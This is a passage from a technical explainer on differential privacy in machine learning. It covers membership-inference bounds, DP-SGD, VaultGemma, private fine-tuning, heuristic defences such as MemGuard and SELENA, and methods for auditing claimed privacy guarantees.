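Whatever method an attacker uses, it amounts to a rule that answers "member" for some models and "non-member" for the rest. Let *S* be the set of models for which the answer is "member". If the record was in the training data, the probability that the model falls in *S* is the attack's true-positive rate. If it wasn't, that probability is the false-positive rate. Putting these into the definition gives

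TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ.

The same reasoning applies to the models outside *S*, with the two datasets swapped. The attacker correctly answers "non-member" with probability 1 − FPR and misses a member with probability 1 − TPR, so 1 − FPR ≤ e^ε · (1 − TPR) + δ. Rearranging gives

TPR ≤ 1 − (1 − FPR − δ)/e^ε.

Kairouz and colleagues also prove the converse, that a program is differentially private if every possible attack obeys both inequalities. The definition is therefore equivalent to a limit on membership attacks.

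At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, and with a delta small enough to ignore, the true-positive rate of any attack can be at most e^ε times 0.1%. At an epsilon of 2, e^ε is 7.39, so the limit is 0.74%. At an epsilon of 8, e^ε is 2,981, and the product is 298%, which sets no limit. The other inequality in the definition limits the rate to 1 − 0.999/2,981, or 99.97%, so an almost perfect attack would be consistent with the guarantee.

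| Epsilon | Highest possible TPR at 0.1% FPR | Highest possible accuracy on an even mix | Highest possible precision at a prior of 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11% | 52.5% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 0.27% | 73.1% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 0.74% | 88.1% | 6.9% |
| 4 | 5.5% | 98.2% | 36% |
| 6 | 40% | 99.8% | 80% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 99.97% | 97% |

LiRA found 8.4% of members on CIFAR-10 at this false-positive rate, which an epsilon of 4 would already rule out. We can calculate the precision column because flagging an example multiplies its odds of membership by TPR/FPR, which can't exceed e^ε.

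*That which we call private* (2019) uses the formula TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ to show that an attacker's advantage in the membership game is at most about 1 − e^−ε, or 0.86 at an epsilon of 2. Using both inequalities lowers this bound to (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1), or 0.76, which corresponds to the 88.1% accuracy in the table.

### How DP-SGD works

The standard way to train a neural network with this guarantee is DP-SGD, in the form that Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, described. It works on gradients. A record's gradient is a list with one number for each weight in the model, giving the direction in which to change the weights to lower the loss on that record. The longer the gradient, the harder the record pulls on the model. The developer's program:

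1. picks a random batch, giving every record the same small chance of inclusion;
2. computes a separate gradient for each record in the batch;
3. clips the gradients, shrinking any that is longer than a fixed limit *C* to length *C* without changing its direction;
4. adds up the clipped gradients, adds random noise to every number in the sum, and divides by the batch size;
5. changes the weights accordingly, and starts again with a new batch;
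6. calculates the total epsilon and delta after the last step.

Suppose *C* is 1 and three records have gradients of length 0.4, 0.9 and 12. The third record, which might be a mislabelled scan or a patient with a very unusual history, would dominate the batch in ordinary training. After clipping, no record can move the sum by more than 1, so noise of a fixed size can hide the presence of any of them. The developer chooses a noise multiplier, σ, and the noise comes from a bell curve with a standard deviation of σ times *C*.

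Both clipping and noise are necessary. A gradient can be any length, so no fixed amount of noise would be enough without clipping, and clipping alone does not provide differential privacy.

The accounting in step 6 is difficult because every training step uses some of the privacy budget. Random batches reduce the amount used, since any given record is missing from most of them. Abadi and colleagues work through a case with 10,000 steps, batches of 1% of the data, a noise multiplier of 4 and a delta of 0.00001. The best general theorem then available gave an epsilon of 9.34, while their method gave 1.26 for the same model and noise. This lowered the upper bound on an attack's true-positive rate, at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, from nearly 100% to 0.35%. A published epsilon is an upper limit on the leakage, and a better calculation may lower it. In their analysis, epsilon grows with the square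 root of the number of steps, so training four times as long roughly doubles it.

### Why real attacks fall short of the limit

In practice, models with an epsilon of 8 resist most attacks, though the guarantee alone doesn't explain why. Lowy, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does Differential Privacy with Large Epsilon Defend Against Practical Membership Inference*, attribute the gap between the guarantee and practice to two worst-case assumptions. The definition allows for an attacker who knows every other record in the training data exactly, and the guarantee must hold for every possible dataset, including those hardest to protect.

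A weaker standard than differential privacy assumes a more ordinary attacker, who knows a pool of people from which the developer drew half at random, but not which half. In simulations of a simple private method that picks an answer from a list at random while favouring good answers, the epsilon against this attacker was as little as one seventy-fifth of the standard epsilon. An epsilon of 7.5 would then act like 0.1, and the attacker could be right at most 52.5% of the time instead of 99.9%. The gap narrowed as the simulated records became more spread out, because outliers became more likely. So the people most exposed to membership inference probably benefit least from the attacker's ignorance. The simulations used artificial data and no neural network, so the factor of 75 is an illustration.

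The privacy bound for DP-SGD is also loose because its accounting covers an attacker who sees every noisy update, while most real attackers see only the final model.

Weak attackers also do badly against language models fine-tuned with differential privacy. Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, ran the window-based attack WBC on four models with one to two billion parameters. At epsilons of 3, 5 and 8, its AUC was about 0.5 in every case. Without differential privacy, its AUC exceeded 0.96 on several of the models.

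A better-equipped attacker is much more successful. In *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models*, Marek, Rossi and colleagues (2026) attacked a billion-parameter Pythia model after private fine-tuning at an epsilon of 8. An attacker who used only the public base model as a reference averaged an AUC of 0.51 on data unlike the pre-training data and 0.55 on similar data. With RMIA and a reference model fine-tuned the same way as the target, on other data from the same source, the averages were 0.73 and 0.78.

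These higher figures may be unreliable. No attack should average much above 0.53 at an epsilon of 0.1, but Marek and colleagues report averages of 0.61 and 0.64, and single results as high as 0.80. Something in the training, the accounting or the test must be wrong, although the ranking of attackers may still be right. This error also undermines their advice to use epsilons below 0.1.

A large epsilon therefore gives good practical protection against an attacker with limited knowledge, but very little assurance against one who knows most of the data. Attackers who insert their own records are closer to the second case, because they know part of the training set exactly. As Abadi and colleagues point out, the guarantee holds even if the attacker controls all the other records. At an epsilon of 2, it would still cap a poisoning attack at 0.74%.

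### Why accuracy, computing and small groups suffer

DP-SGD loses accuracy because clipping distorts the average gradient and adding noise makes it less precise. The developer can't make up for this by training longer, since more steps require more noise to stay within the same privacy budget. Rao, Hawkins and colleagues (2026) note in *End-to-End Differential Privacy in Training Deep Neural Network Classifiers* that even at moderate epsilons, DP-SGD leaves models much less accurate than ordinary training does.

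DP-SGD takes more computing than ordinary training because it has to compute and clip a gradient for every record, while ordinary training needs only the average gradient of a batch. Using large batches adds even more computing, but it helps because the noise doesn't grow with the batch, so dividing by more records makes the noise smaller relative to the signal.

McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, measured these trade-offs by training models with 4.5 million to 778 million parameters at 18 noise levels. For a fixed amount of computing, the best model under differential privacy was usually at least ten times smaller than the best one without it, because the computing had to go into larger batches. Choosing the model size, batch size and number of steps well cut the computing needed by a factor of 5 to 100 compared with baseline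 settings. But extra computing sometimes barely helped unless the developer also had more data or accepted a larger epsilon, so a small hospital with limited data may not be able to improve its model much by renting more chips alone.

Small groups lose the most accuracy. Suppose 20 of 100,000 patients have a rare disease and each batch contains about 1,000 records. Roughly four batches in five will include none of the 20, and most of the others will include one, whose clipped gradient the noise can easily drown out. Patients with common conditions contribute hundreds of similar gradients to each batch, so their combined signal remains detectable. Unusual records also tend to have longer gradients, so clipping removes more from them. *DP-SGD vs PATE* (2021) compares how unevenly the two methods reduce accuracy across groups. PATE trains models on separate parts of the private data, then uses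 their noisy votes to train another model.

Part of the loss of usefulness that Jebreel and colleagues object to is unavoidable under the definition of differential privacy. If one patient's record reliably changed a model's answers, those answers would reveal that the record was in the training data. For a rare disease, though, the loss shrinks as the number of patients grows.

*The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues, 2026) tests how often a fact must appear before a model trained with differential privacy learns it. The researchers trained GPT-2 on invented facts, such as the capital of a fictional country, repeating each one 1 to 60 times in each of 15 passes. Without noise, the model learned facts that appeared once per pass. At an epsilon of 30 it needed 60 repetitions per pass, and at 13 or below it learned none of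 the facts. The test used only 30 facts, and a developer can reach the same epsilon with less noise on a much larger dataset, so these thresholds probably won't carry over.

### VaultGemma

Google's VaultGemma, released in September 2025, is the best-documented example of a language model trained from scratch with differential privacy. It has a billion parameters and was the largest such open model at release. According to its technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), the privacy guarantee applies to each sequence of 1,024 tokens, with an epsilon of at most 2 and a delta of about one in nine billion.

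Google used the same 13 trillion tokens of text as for its Gemma 2 models, and 2,048 of its own TPU chips. Training took 100,000 steps with about 518,000 sequences in each, so an average sequence came up about four times. The large batches made the training possible. With a noise multiplier of 0.614, the noise in the average gradient was about 1.2 millionths of the clipping limit for each weight. Over a billion weights, that gives a noise vector about 4% as long as the limit, which is also the maximum length of the average gradient. With batches of 1,000 and the same multiplier, the noise vector would have been about 19 times as long as the limit.

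The technical report compares the result with Gemma 3, a similar-sized Google model trained without differential privacy, and with OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019. Scores are percentages.

| Benchmark | VaultGemma, 1 billion parameters | Gemma 3, 1 billion | GPT-2, 1.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science questions) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
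| TriviaQA (factual questions) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Google describes VaultGemma as about as useful as a non-private model from about five years earlier. Some of its gap to Gemma 3 comes from using the older Gemma 2 design rather than from privacy. But the steep drop on TriviaQA is expected from a method that suppresses rare facts.

Ramesh and colleagues found a similar pattern when they had models write encyclopedia articles and used another model to check each claim against the original article. On science topics, the originals supported 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims and 50.3% of those from a Gemma 2 model trained on the same data mixture, although the Gemma 2 model has twice as many parameters. GPT-2, which predates those articles, scored 39.1%.

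In return, VaultGemma showed no sign of reciting its training data. Google gave the model 50 tokens from each of about a million training samples and checked whether it continued with the next 50, allowing for small differences. It never did, while every non-private Gemma model did at a detectable rate.

### Private fine-tuning

Most organisations with sensitive data would start from a public model and use differential privacy only when fine-tuning it. The model needs much less private training this way because it has already learned the language in pre-training. The guarantee covers only the fine-tuning data, so it does not protect any copy of a patient's record in the pre-training data.

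Noor and colleagues measured the benefits and drawbacks of differential privacy by fine-tuning four models on 75,000 examples each. They used LoRA, which trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. They planted 800 email addresses and phone numbers among the examples, repeating each between 1 and 50 times. The attacker gave the model the text leading up to a secret and asked it to complete the secret. Without privacy, Llama 3.2 correctly completed 16% of the secrets that appeared five times and 95% of those that appeared 20 times. At an epsilon of 5, none of the four models produced a secret in 9,600 attempts, or when the attacker drew ten random answers for each.

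Differential privacy greatly reduced accuracy, as the table shows for two of the fine-tuning tasks. In MNLI, the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. In AG News, it sorts news stories into four topics.

| Model | MNLI: ordinary | MNLI: epsilon 5 | AG News: ordinary | AG News: epsilon 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 78.8% | 47.4% | 89.9% | 77.8% |
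| Gemma 2, 2 billion | 86.5% | 73.8% | 90.1% | 83.3% |
| Gemma 3, 1 billion | 74.6% | 58.0% | 89.6% | 74.7% |
| VaultGemma, 1 billion | 54.1% | 32.4% | 88.7% | 47.8% |

VaultGemma did no better than guessing on MNLI, which has three possible answers. These figures probably overstate how much accuracy private training has to lose. To keep the comparison fair, the experiments used identical settings with and without noise, including batches of only 64 examples, and private training needs far larger batches. Clipping without noise barely reduced accuracy, but it didn't reliably prevent extraction. It delayed extraction from Llama, but every secret that appeared 50 times was still extracted. With Gemma 3, it raised the share of secrets extracted at 50 repetitions from 62% to 83%.

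Private fine-tuning can also fail to teach a model new material. Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned the six-billion-parameter GPT-J on Wikipedia articles about AI written after its training cutoff. Without privacy protection, the share of supported claims in the articles it generated rose from 32.9% to 37.7%. With an epsilon of 16 the share rose only to 33.8%, and with an epsilon of 8 it was 31.6%, slightly below the model's score before fine-tuning. People who checked a sample of the claims also found more errors in the private model's text. Private fine-tuning did not harm knowledge from pre-training. The private models often did better on perplexity, the usual measure of how well a model predicts text, so a developer who tracks only perplexity could miss the problem.

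Private training methods are improving. *DP-SelFT* (2026) selects which parts of the model receive the noisy updates, and reports consistently better results than earlier methods at the same guarantee. According to *JAX-Privacy* (2026), Google has used its own library to fine-tune models with several billion parameters on thousands of machines, but building private training correctly into existing code is still hard. Private training is therefore feasible at scale, at least for a company with Google's resources, but these advances don't remove the loss on rare facts.

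### A record, a sequence or a person

The definition of differential privacy compares datasets that differ by one record, and the developer decides what one record is. It might be an email, a scan, 1,024 tokens of text or everything one person contributed. The same epsilon gives a very different guarantee in each case.

*Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Chua, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses emails from the energy company Enron as an example. Half of the senders in its training set wrote two emails or fewer, but one wrote 5,049. If the guarantee for each email has an epsilon of ε, the guarantee for someone who sent *k* emails has an epsilon of *k* times ε, and delta grows as well. With an epsilon of 1 per email, someone who sent two emails has an epsilon of 2, and someone who sent eight has an epsilon of 8, which rules out almost nothing.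 The most prolific sender has no meaningful guarantee. Tighter calculations for DP-SGD give lower epsilons, but the protection still weakens as a person contributes more data.

VaultGemma's privacy guarantee applies to each sequence of text, with an epsilon of 2. A person whose writing fills four sequences, or about 3,000 words, has an epsilon of up to 8. Google's data mixture could also include the same document up to seven times, and the guarantee counts each copy separately, so a short document included seven times could have an epsilon of 14. In their blog post *VaultGemma*, Sinha and McKenna (2025) explain that the model essentially hasn't learned a fact that appears in only one sequence, but can generally supply one that appears in many. They recommend a guarantee that covers all of a user's data wherever a developer can tell whose data is whose.

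The planted phone numbers are a similar case. At an epsilon of 5 per example, a number that appears 50 times has a formal epsilon of 250. Nobody extracted it, which is a useful experimental result, but the guarantee didn't ensure that.

Chua and colleagues tested two ways to protect each sender equally. One caps every sender at *k* emails and adds enough noise to hide all *k*. The other adapts DP-SGD to draw batches of people, average each person's gradients and clip that average, so that a prolific sender can influence the model no more than anyone else can. Both leave the model less to learn from, because the roughly 240,000 emails come from only about 18,000 senders, and it is harder to hide one sender among 18,000 than one email among 240,000.

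They fine-tuned a small GPT-2 model and measured perplexity, where lower is better. With a cap of ten emails, perplexity was 19.5 without noise, 28.5 at an epsilon of 8 per sender and 35.2 at an epsilon of 1. The second method gave 29.9 and 34.0 at the same epsilons, so neither method was clearly better. On a collection of book summaries, where the unit of privacy was the book, perplexity rose only from 25.6 to 27.3 at an epsilon of 1. How much the noise raises perplexity depends heavily on the data, and a developer can't assume either result will apply to medical notes.

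A hospital can usually link every scan and note to a patient, so it can choose the patient as the unit of privacy protection. A developer who trains on the public web has no list of who wrote what. Even with one, the guarantee would cover only what each person contributed. If a dozen relatives, reporters and former colleagues wrote about someone's illness, a model could learn about the illness even under a strict guarantee for each author.

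## Do cheaper defences work, and can an auditor test them?

Differential privacy provably limits every possible attack, but it makes models less accurate, especially on rare cases. Many developers would rather use defences that reduce accuracy less. Those defences have no such proof, so the evidence for each one comes from experiments in which particular attacks failed. Several of those experiments used weak attacks, and researchers who tried stronger ones got very different results.

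### Hiding the confidence scores

An operator can make a model reveal less without retraining it by returning only the few highest scores, rounding them, or returning the label alone. With MemGuard, a 2019 defence, the operator instead trains an attack classifier and adds to each output the smallest amount of noise that makes this classifier rate member and non-member as equally likely. The noise never changes the top label, so the model stays as accurate as before.

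MemGuard's developers reported attack accuracies of about 50% on an even mix of members and non-members, the same as guessing. *Systematic Evaluation of Privacy Risks of Machine Learning Models* (Song and Mittal, 2020) reported attacks on MemGuard that were right 69.1% of the time on a model trained on people's location check-ins, and 74.2% on one trained on Texas hospital records. Guessing that every correctly labelled record was a member, without using the confidence scores, was right 68.7% and 74.2% of the time, because the models labelled nearly all of their training records correctly but only 61% and 52% of new ones. MemGuard can't affect this attack because it doesn't change the labels. It did weaken attacks that use the scores, which had reached 81.1% and 79.4% accuracy without it.

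HAMP, a later defence, trains the model to be less confident and then replaces its scores with random ones in the same order. Against CIFAR-10 models with HAMP, LiRA found only 2.1% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. In *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) ignored the scores and recorded which of 18 shifted and mirrored copies of each picture the model labelled correctly. They found nearly three times as many members.

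Hiding the scores makes an attack harder but doesn't reduce the model's dependence on its training records. It also does nothing against an attacker who has the weights.

### Fitting the training data less closely

Regularisation keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely, for example by penalising large weights. Early stopping ends training sooner. Many developers use both anyway, because they tend to make a model better on new data.

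Adversarial regularisation targets membership inference directly by training an attack classifier alongside the model. At every step, the classifier learns to tell training records from a second set of records, and the model then learns to predict well while fooling the classifier. The defence's inventors reported attack accuracies of 51.6% on shopping records and 51.0% on hospital records. Song and Mittal ran their own attacks on models trained this way and on ordinary models whose training they had stopped early, at about the same test accuracy.

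| Training | Shopping: test accuracy | Shopping: best attack | Hospital: test accuracy | Hospital: best attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 80.9% | 67.6% | 52.3% | 67.8% |
| Adversarial regularisation | 76.6% | 59.5% | 46.4% | 58.6% |
| Early stopping | 76.4% | 59.2% | 47.9% | 59.5% |

The extra classifier and the extra data gained essentially nothing over stopping early.

*MEMBERSHIP-DOCTOR* (He, Li and colleagues, 2022) tested six defences against nine attacks on image classifiers. Training on altered copies of each picture did best overall, greatly weakening the attacks and raising accuracy. Attackers did better when they trained reference models on the same kinds of altered copies, but the defended models still leaked less than models trained without the copies. Label smoothing, which trains the model towards "probably a cat" instead of "certainly a cat", made the attacks slightly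 more successful and the models slightly worse.

The best recent evidence for ordinary precautions comes from Jebreel and Sánchez, who cut LiRA's success on CIFAR-10 more than tenfold while improving the model's accuracy. On shopping records, their precautions reduced LiRA's true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 0.1% from 4.5% to 0.8%, but also reduced test accuracy from 94.9% to 93.2%. Against a traffic-sign model, LiRA's true-positive rate at the same false-positive rate was about 0.3% before they added any precautions. That model's average loss on new pictures was only 1.4 times its loss on training pictures, and across their models this ratio predicted LiRA's success well. A developer can calculate the ratio in minutes without running an attack.

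These are all results for ordinary records, most of which were never very exposed.

### Training the final model indirectly

Some defences keep the final model from training directly on the private records. SELENA trains 25 models on overlapping parts of the data, and the final model learns to copy, for each record, the predictions of the models that did not train on it. Its outputs on members should therefore resemble a model's outputs on non-members. MIAShield, listed in the survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), applies a similar idea at query time by leaving out any model in the group that trained on the queried record.

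In data-free distillation, the developer trains a first model on the private data, uses that model to generate synthetic pictures, and trains a second model on those pictures and the first model's predictions for them. Some researchers have argued that this protects privacy because the synthetic pictures don't look like the training pictures.

### What happened to the most exposed records

Aerni and colleagues first measured how much exposure varies between pictures. Using 20,000 CIFAR-10 models, each trained on a random half of the pictures, they calculated LiRA's true-positive rate separately for every picture. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the usual whole-dataset rate was about 4%, but the rate for the most exposed picture was 99.9%.

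Training 20,000 models for every defence is impractical, so the researchers used canaries, records that a tester plants in the training data to see whether an attack can detect them. They trained 64 models per defence, each on a random half of 500 canaries and all of the other 49,500 pictures. Each model served as the target once, with the other 63 as reference models. This gave 16,000 tests on canaries that were not in the target's training data, enough to measure a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

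Most of the canaries were pictures with random wrong labels. A model is confident in a wrong label only if it has memorised that label. The table gives true-positive rates at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

| Defence | Test accuracy | LiRA on ordinary pictures | Adapted attack on canaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.5% | 13.4% | 100% |
| HAMP | 88.3% | 2.1% | 28.5% |
| RelaxLoss (keeps the training loss above a floor) | 88.9% | 2.2% | 74.1% |
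| SELENA | 93.1% | 6.8% | 52.7% |
| Data-free distillation | 92.4% | 1.3% | 72.2% |
| DP-SGD, tuned for at least 88% accuracy | 88.3% | 0.7% | 2.7% |
| DP-SGD, tuned for 91% accuracy | 91.1% | 2.2% | 9.5% |
| DP-SGD, pushed towards 92% accuracy | 91.9% | 4.8% | 63.2% |

Data-free distillation looked the safest of the four cheaper defences on ordinary pictures, and was among the worst on canaries.

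Testing SELENA required a different canary. Its designers had proved that its group of models reveals nothing about a record to someone who queries it only on that record. But the final model learns from the group's predictions on every training record. If a mislabelled picture has a near-duplicate in the data, some of the models that answer for the duplicate have trained on the mislabelled picture, and they pass its wrong label on to the final model. Aerni and colleagues so gave each mislabelled canary a correctly labelled twin. The twin was in the training data only half the time, which limited the attack to about 50%. When they put a copy of every mislabelled canary in all of the models' training data, the rate was 99.7%. CIFAR-10 has natural pairs like this, such as a hairless cat that looks like a small dog in another picture.

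The DP-SGD models in the table have almost no formal guarantee. Their epsilons are above 3,000, and the 91% model's is above 100 million. DP-SGD is in effect another heuristic defence here, and it probably works because clipping still limits how much any single record can influence the model. At matching accuracy it beat every other heuristic defence by a wide margin, and it took about as much computing as the least compute-intensive of them.

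That is a strong result on one dataset of small pictures, without public data for pre-training. But SELENA and data-free distillation were more accurate than the 91% DP-SGD model, and DP-SGD failed on the canaries when pushed towards 92%. The last few points of accuracy may require memorising unusual pictures, in which case no defence could protect those pictures and still reach that accuracy.

In undefended models, the most exposed genuine picture was about as easy to detect as the canaries. This weakens the objection that a picture with a random wrong label is more extreme than any real record. Jebreel and Sánchez's low figures are averages over ordinary pictures, like the middle column of the table, so they don't establish how well strong regularisation protects outliers.

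### Changing the data, or who can query the model

Removing duplicates mainly prevents recitation. Noor and colleagues' undefended Llama model was more likely to complete a planted secret the more often that secret appeared in its training data. The effect on membership inference is less clear. Duan and colleagues found slightly weaker attacks on models trained on de-duplicated text, but Dodd and colleagues point out that near-duplicates can hide a record, because the model would behave much the same without it. Removing the copies may therefore make the remaining one easier to detect. De-duplication still seems right, because an attacker's doubt about which copy the model saw does little to protect a patient whose letter appears ten times.

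Records can't leak if the developer leaves them out of the training data, and nor can fields such as postcode or diagnosis. Training on a random sample also gives people some deniability. Suppose a model trains on every HIV patient in a region, and an attacker thinks there is a 10% chance that a neighbour has HIV. If the attack has a true-positive rate of 10% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, and it flags the neighbour as a training member, that chance rises to 92%. If the developer trains on a random tenth of the patients instead, it rises to only about 55%. But a smaller training set usually makes a model less accurate and more prone to memorise, so the attack would probably work better than this calculation assumes.

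Rate limits stop attacks that need many queries. The early label-only distance attack took about 2,500 queries per record, but LiRA takes at most 18 per image and OSLO takes one, so a limit low enough to stop these newer attacks would also stop ordinary customers. A limit still slows down someone who wants to screen thousands of people or copy the model. Access control keeps strangers out and logs who asked what. An insurer with a legitimate account would still get in, and neither measure helps after the developer releases the weights.

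### Simulating an attack

A developer can test a model by attacking it. They hold back some records at random, train the model on the rest, train reference models with the same procedure, and measure how many members the attack identifies at a fixed low false-positive rate. Because the developer knows the members, the training procedure and the defence, this test should identify at least as many members as an outsider could with the same attack. It doesn't measure the model's resistance to attacks that the developer didn't try.

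The test has to account for the defence. Song and Mittal note that four of the six attacks used to evaluate MemGuard assumed an attacker who did not know about it. They recommend that the tester build the attack after the defence is in place, with reference models that use the same defence.

Training reference models for every version of a model takes a lot of compute, so a developer might first use a screen that needs less, such as the ratio of test to training loss or Dodd and colleagues' estimate of LiRA's success. They suggest choosing the form of the estimate by the shape of the losses. When new records have a long tail of high losses, as with most image classifiers, the size of that tail predicts LiRA's success better. When the losses are roughly symmetric, the loss attack's AUC is the better predictor. On five GPT-2 models of 10 million to a billion parameters, the estimate based on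 AUC had a typical error of 1.8 percentage points.

### Auditing a claimed epsilon

A privacy audit uses membership inference to check a claim of differential privacy. An attack that beats the guaranteed limit on its true-positive rate disproves the claim. Leaving out delta, that limit rearranges to

ε ≥ ln(TPR/FPR).

If an attack identifies 30% of members at a false-positive rate of 1%, epsilon is at least ln 30, or about 3.4, so a claimed epsilon of 2 is wrong. The auditor also has to allow for sampling error in both rates.

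The proof gives an upper bound on epsilon and the audit gives a lower bound. The true value lies between them if the proof and the code are correct, so a lower bound above the upper bound means there is a mistake somewhere. Marek and colleagues in effect ran such an audit by accident when they obtained AUCs of up to 0.80 at an epsilon of 0.1.

The classic auditing method picks one canary and trains hundreds of models, half of them with the canary in their training data. In *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD*, Modi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) trained 400 small models per audit, which took 5 to 20 high-end GPUs for 5 to 30 hours. Training that many large language models for an audit would be impractical.

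### What one training run can show

Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023), in *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, replaced many runs with many canaries. The auditor:

1. prepares a set of canaries and flips a coin for each to decide whether it goes into the training data;
2. trains the model once;
3. scores every canary, for instance by the model's loss on it;
4. guesses that the canaries that look most like members were included and those that look least like members were not, and makes no guess about the rest;
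5. counts the correct guesses.

If the model's epsilon is ε and its delta is negligible, each guess has at most an e^ε/(e^ε + 1) chance of being right. That is 73.1% at an epsilon of 1 and 88.1% at 2. Suppose an auditor gets 800 of 1,000 guesses right. At an epsilon of 1, more than about 754 correct guesses would occur at most one time in 20, so a claimed epsilon of 1 is almost certainly false. The result shows with 95% confidence that epsilon is at least about 1.25, which neither disproves nor confirms a claim of 2.

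The number of guesses limits how large an epsilon the audit can detect. Even if an auditor made 1,000 guesses and all were correct, they could show only that epsilon is at least about 5.8. Disproving a claimed epsilon of 8 would take about 9,000 guesses, all correct.

Steinke and colleagues audited a CIFAR-10 model with a proven epsilon of at most 4. Using the weights from every step of training, they showed that epsilon was at least 1.8. The canaries lowered the model's accuracy by less than 5%, a loss that a developer might accept in a test but not in a product.

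Keinan, Shenfeld and Ligett (2025), in *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?*, proved that some leaks escape this method even with the best possible canaries. They give three programs with no privacy guarantee at all that a one-run audit would almost always pass:

- A program publishes one training record, chosen at random. The auditor learns about one canary and has to guess about the others.
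- A program publishes its whole dataset one time in 100, say, and otherwise publishes nothing. A single run will probably show nothing.
- A program takes a list of yes-or-no answers and reports only whether the number of yeses is odd. Someone who knows every answer but one can work out the last, but the auditor, who knows none of them, can only guess.

The third problem, interference between records, matters most for DP-SGD, because training adds up the effects of many records at once. Planting more canaries gives the auditor more guesses but also more interference.

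Much recent work tries to narrow this gap. *Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission* (2025) reports that the original method falls short even when auditing the addition of bell-curve noise to a result, however carefully the auditor sets up the test. *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent* (2025) adjusts the canary pictures pixel by pixel to get a tighter audit result. *Detectability without Interference* (2026) describes how to choose canaries that are easy to detect but disturb each other less. *Let's Ask Gauss* (2026) proposes using the distribution of the scores directly, because turning each score into a guess of "in" or "out" discards information.

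### A defence that audits can't see through

Modi and colleagues modified DP-SGD so that the audited epsilon falls close to zero while the proven epsilon stays the same. After each pass through the data, they use the current model to score how unusual each record is, then drop the few most unusual records from each class. On CIFAR-10, this removes a tenth of the data by the end of training. At proven epsilons from 2 to 10, audits with a blank picture as the canary estimated epsilon at about 0 in almost every test on handwritten digits and on one of two kinds of CIFAR-10 model. Accuracy fell by 1.5 points or less in 24 of 25 tests.

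Modi and colleagues suggest that the filtered models may be more private than the proof shows, or that the audits may have a blind spot. A blind spot is plausible when the auditor plants a blank picture, because the filter removes such conspicuous records. But when they planted canaries built to get past the filter, the audited epsilon still fell, though not always to near zero. The filter may also drop real people's unusual records, though the study found the harm to minority groups mild when the groups were large enough or the filter dropped few records.

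### Auditing from outside

A regulator or a patients' group usually can't plant canaries, because that requires control of the training data. *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run* (Cebere, Bleistein and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit of a finished model that needs only some records known to be in the training data and some known not to be.

An auditor who can tell members from non-members by date would wrongly report a leak even from a program that ignores its data, the same problem that undermined WikiMIA. Cebere and colleagues compare this to a medical study in which the patients chose their own treatment. Their correction estimates how likely each record is to be a member from its content alone, and credits the attack only for what it adds to that estimate. It gave usable results on CIFAR-10 and on a small GPT-2 model, with artificial non-members in both cases. When members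 and non-members barely overlap, the correction leaves little to measure. The auditor must also know some of the training records, which often means asking the developer.

### Why "no better than guessing" is a weak condition

If a developer promises that membership inference on a model will do no better than guessing, whether the model passes an audit depends on choices that the promise does not specify.

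An audit's result depends most obviously on which attack the auditor uses. *Evaluating Differential Privacy Against Membership Inference in Federated Learning* (2026) reports a test from a NIST genomics challenge in which several organisations trained a model together. At an epsilon of 200 and a false-positive rate of 1%, LiRA found none of the members, while an attack that combined several signals found 30.8%. An auditor who used only LiRA would have passed the model. The test had only 116 labelled records, so a 1% rate allows at most one false positive, and the 30.8% is imprecise but clearly not zero. At an epsilon of 10, neither attack found any members.

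The choice of records can matter just as much. Aerni and colleagues describe a hypothetical "defence" that reveals whether one particular person is in the training data and protects everyone else perfectly. In a test on 50,000 records, this raises the true-positive rate by at most 0.002 percentage points, and the developer could lower that figure further by testing more records.

A test can also miss a leak if it doesn't measure the attack at a low false-positive rate. An attack that identifies one member in 1,000 with certainty and guesses about the rest has an AUC barely above 0.5, but at a false-positive rate of 0.1% it would find about twice as many members as guessing. Measuring such a low rate takes thousands of non-members. With 200, the tester can't tell 0.1% from 0.4%.

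A useful pass condition specifies the attacks, including one adapted to the defence, the kind of canary, the false-positive rate, the number of non-members, and a limit that the result must stay below after allowing for chance. For example, it could require that LiRA with 64 reference models find no more than 5% of 500 mislabelled canaries at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The DP-SGD model tuned for 88% accuracy would pass, and every other model in Aerni and colleagues' table would fail. Such a condition still tests only against known attacks, and a developer who knows which canaries the tester will use could filter them out.

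### The defences compared

| Defence | What it stops | Cost | Can an outsider check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding or blurring confidence scores | Attacks that need the scores, if the attacker lacks the weights | Almost none, but customers lose the scores | Yes, by looking at the outputs |
| Early stopping, regularisation, altered copies | Much of the average leak; outliers may stay exposed | Regularisation and altered copies: often none, sometimes a point or two of accuracy. Early stopping: about 4.5 points in Song and Mittal's tests | Only by attacking the model with known training records |
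| Adversarial regularisation | About as much as early stopping | 4 to 6 points of accuracy in tests, and extra data | Only by attacking the model with known training records |
| Ensembles and distillation | Much of the average leak, but not the leak from outliers | One or more extra models (25 for SELENA) and some accuracy | Only by attacking the model with known training records |
| Removing duplicates | Mostly recitation | Some computing | Only if the training data is public |
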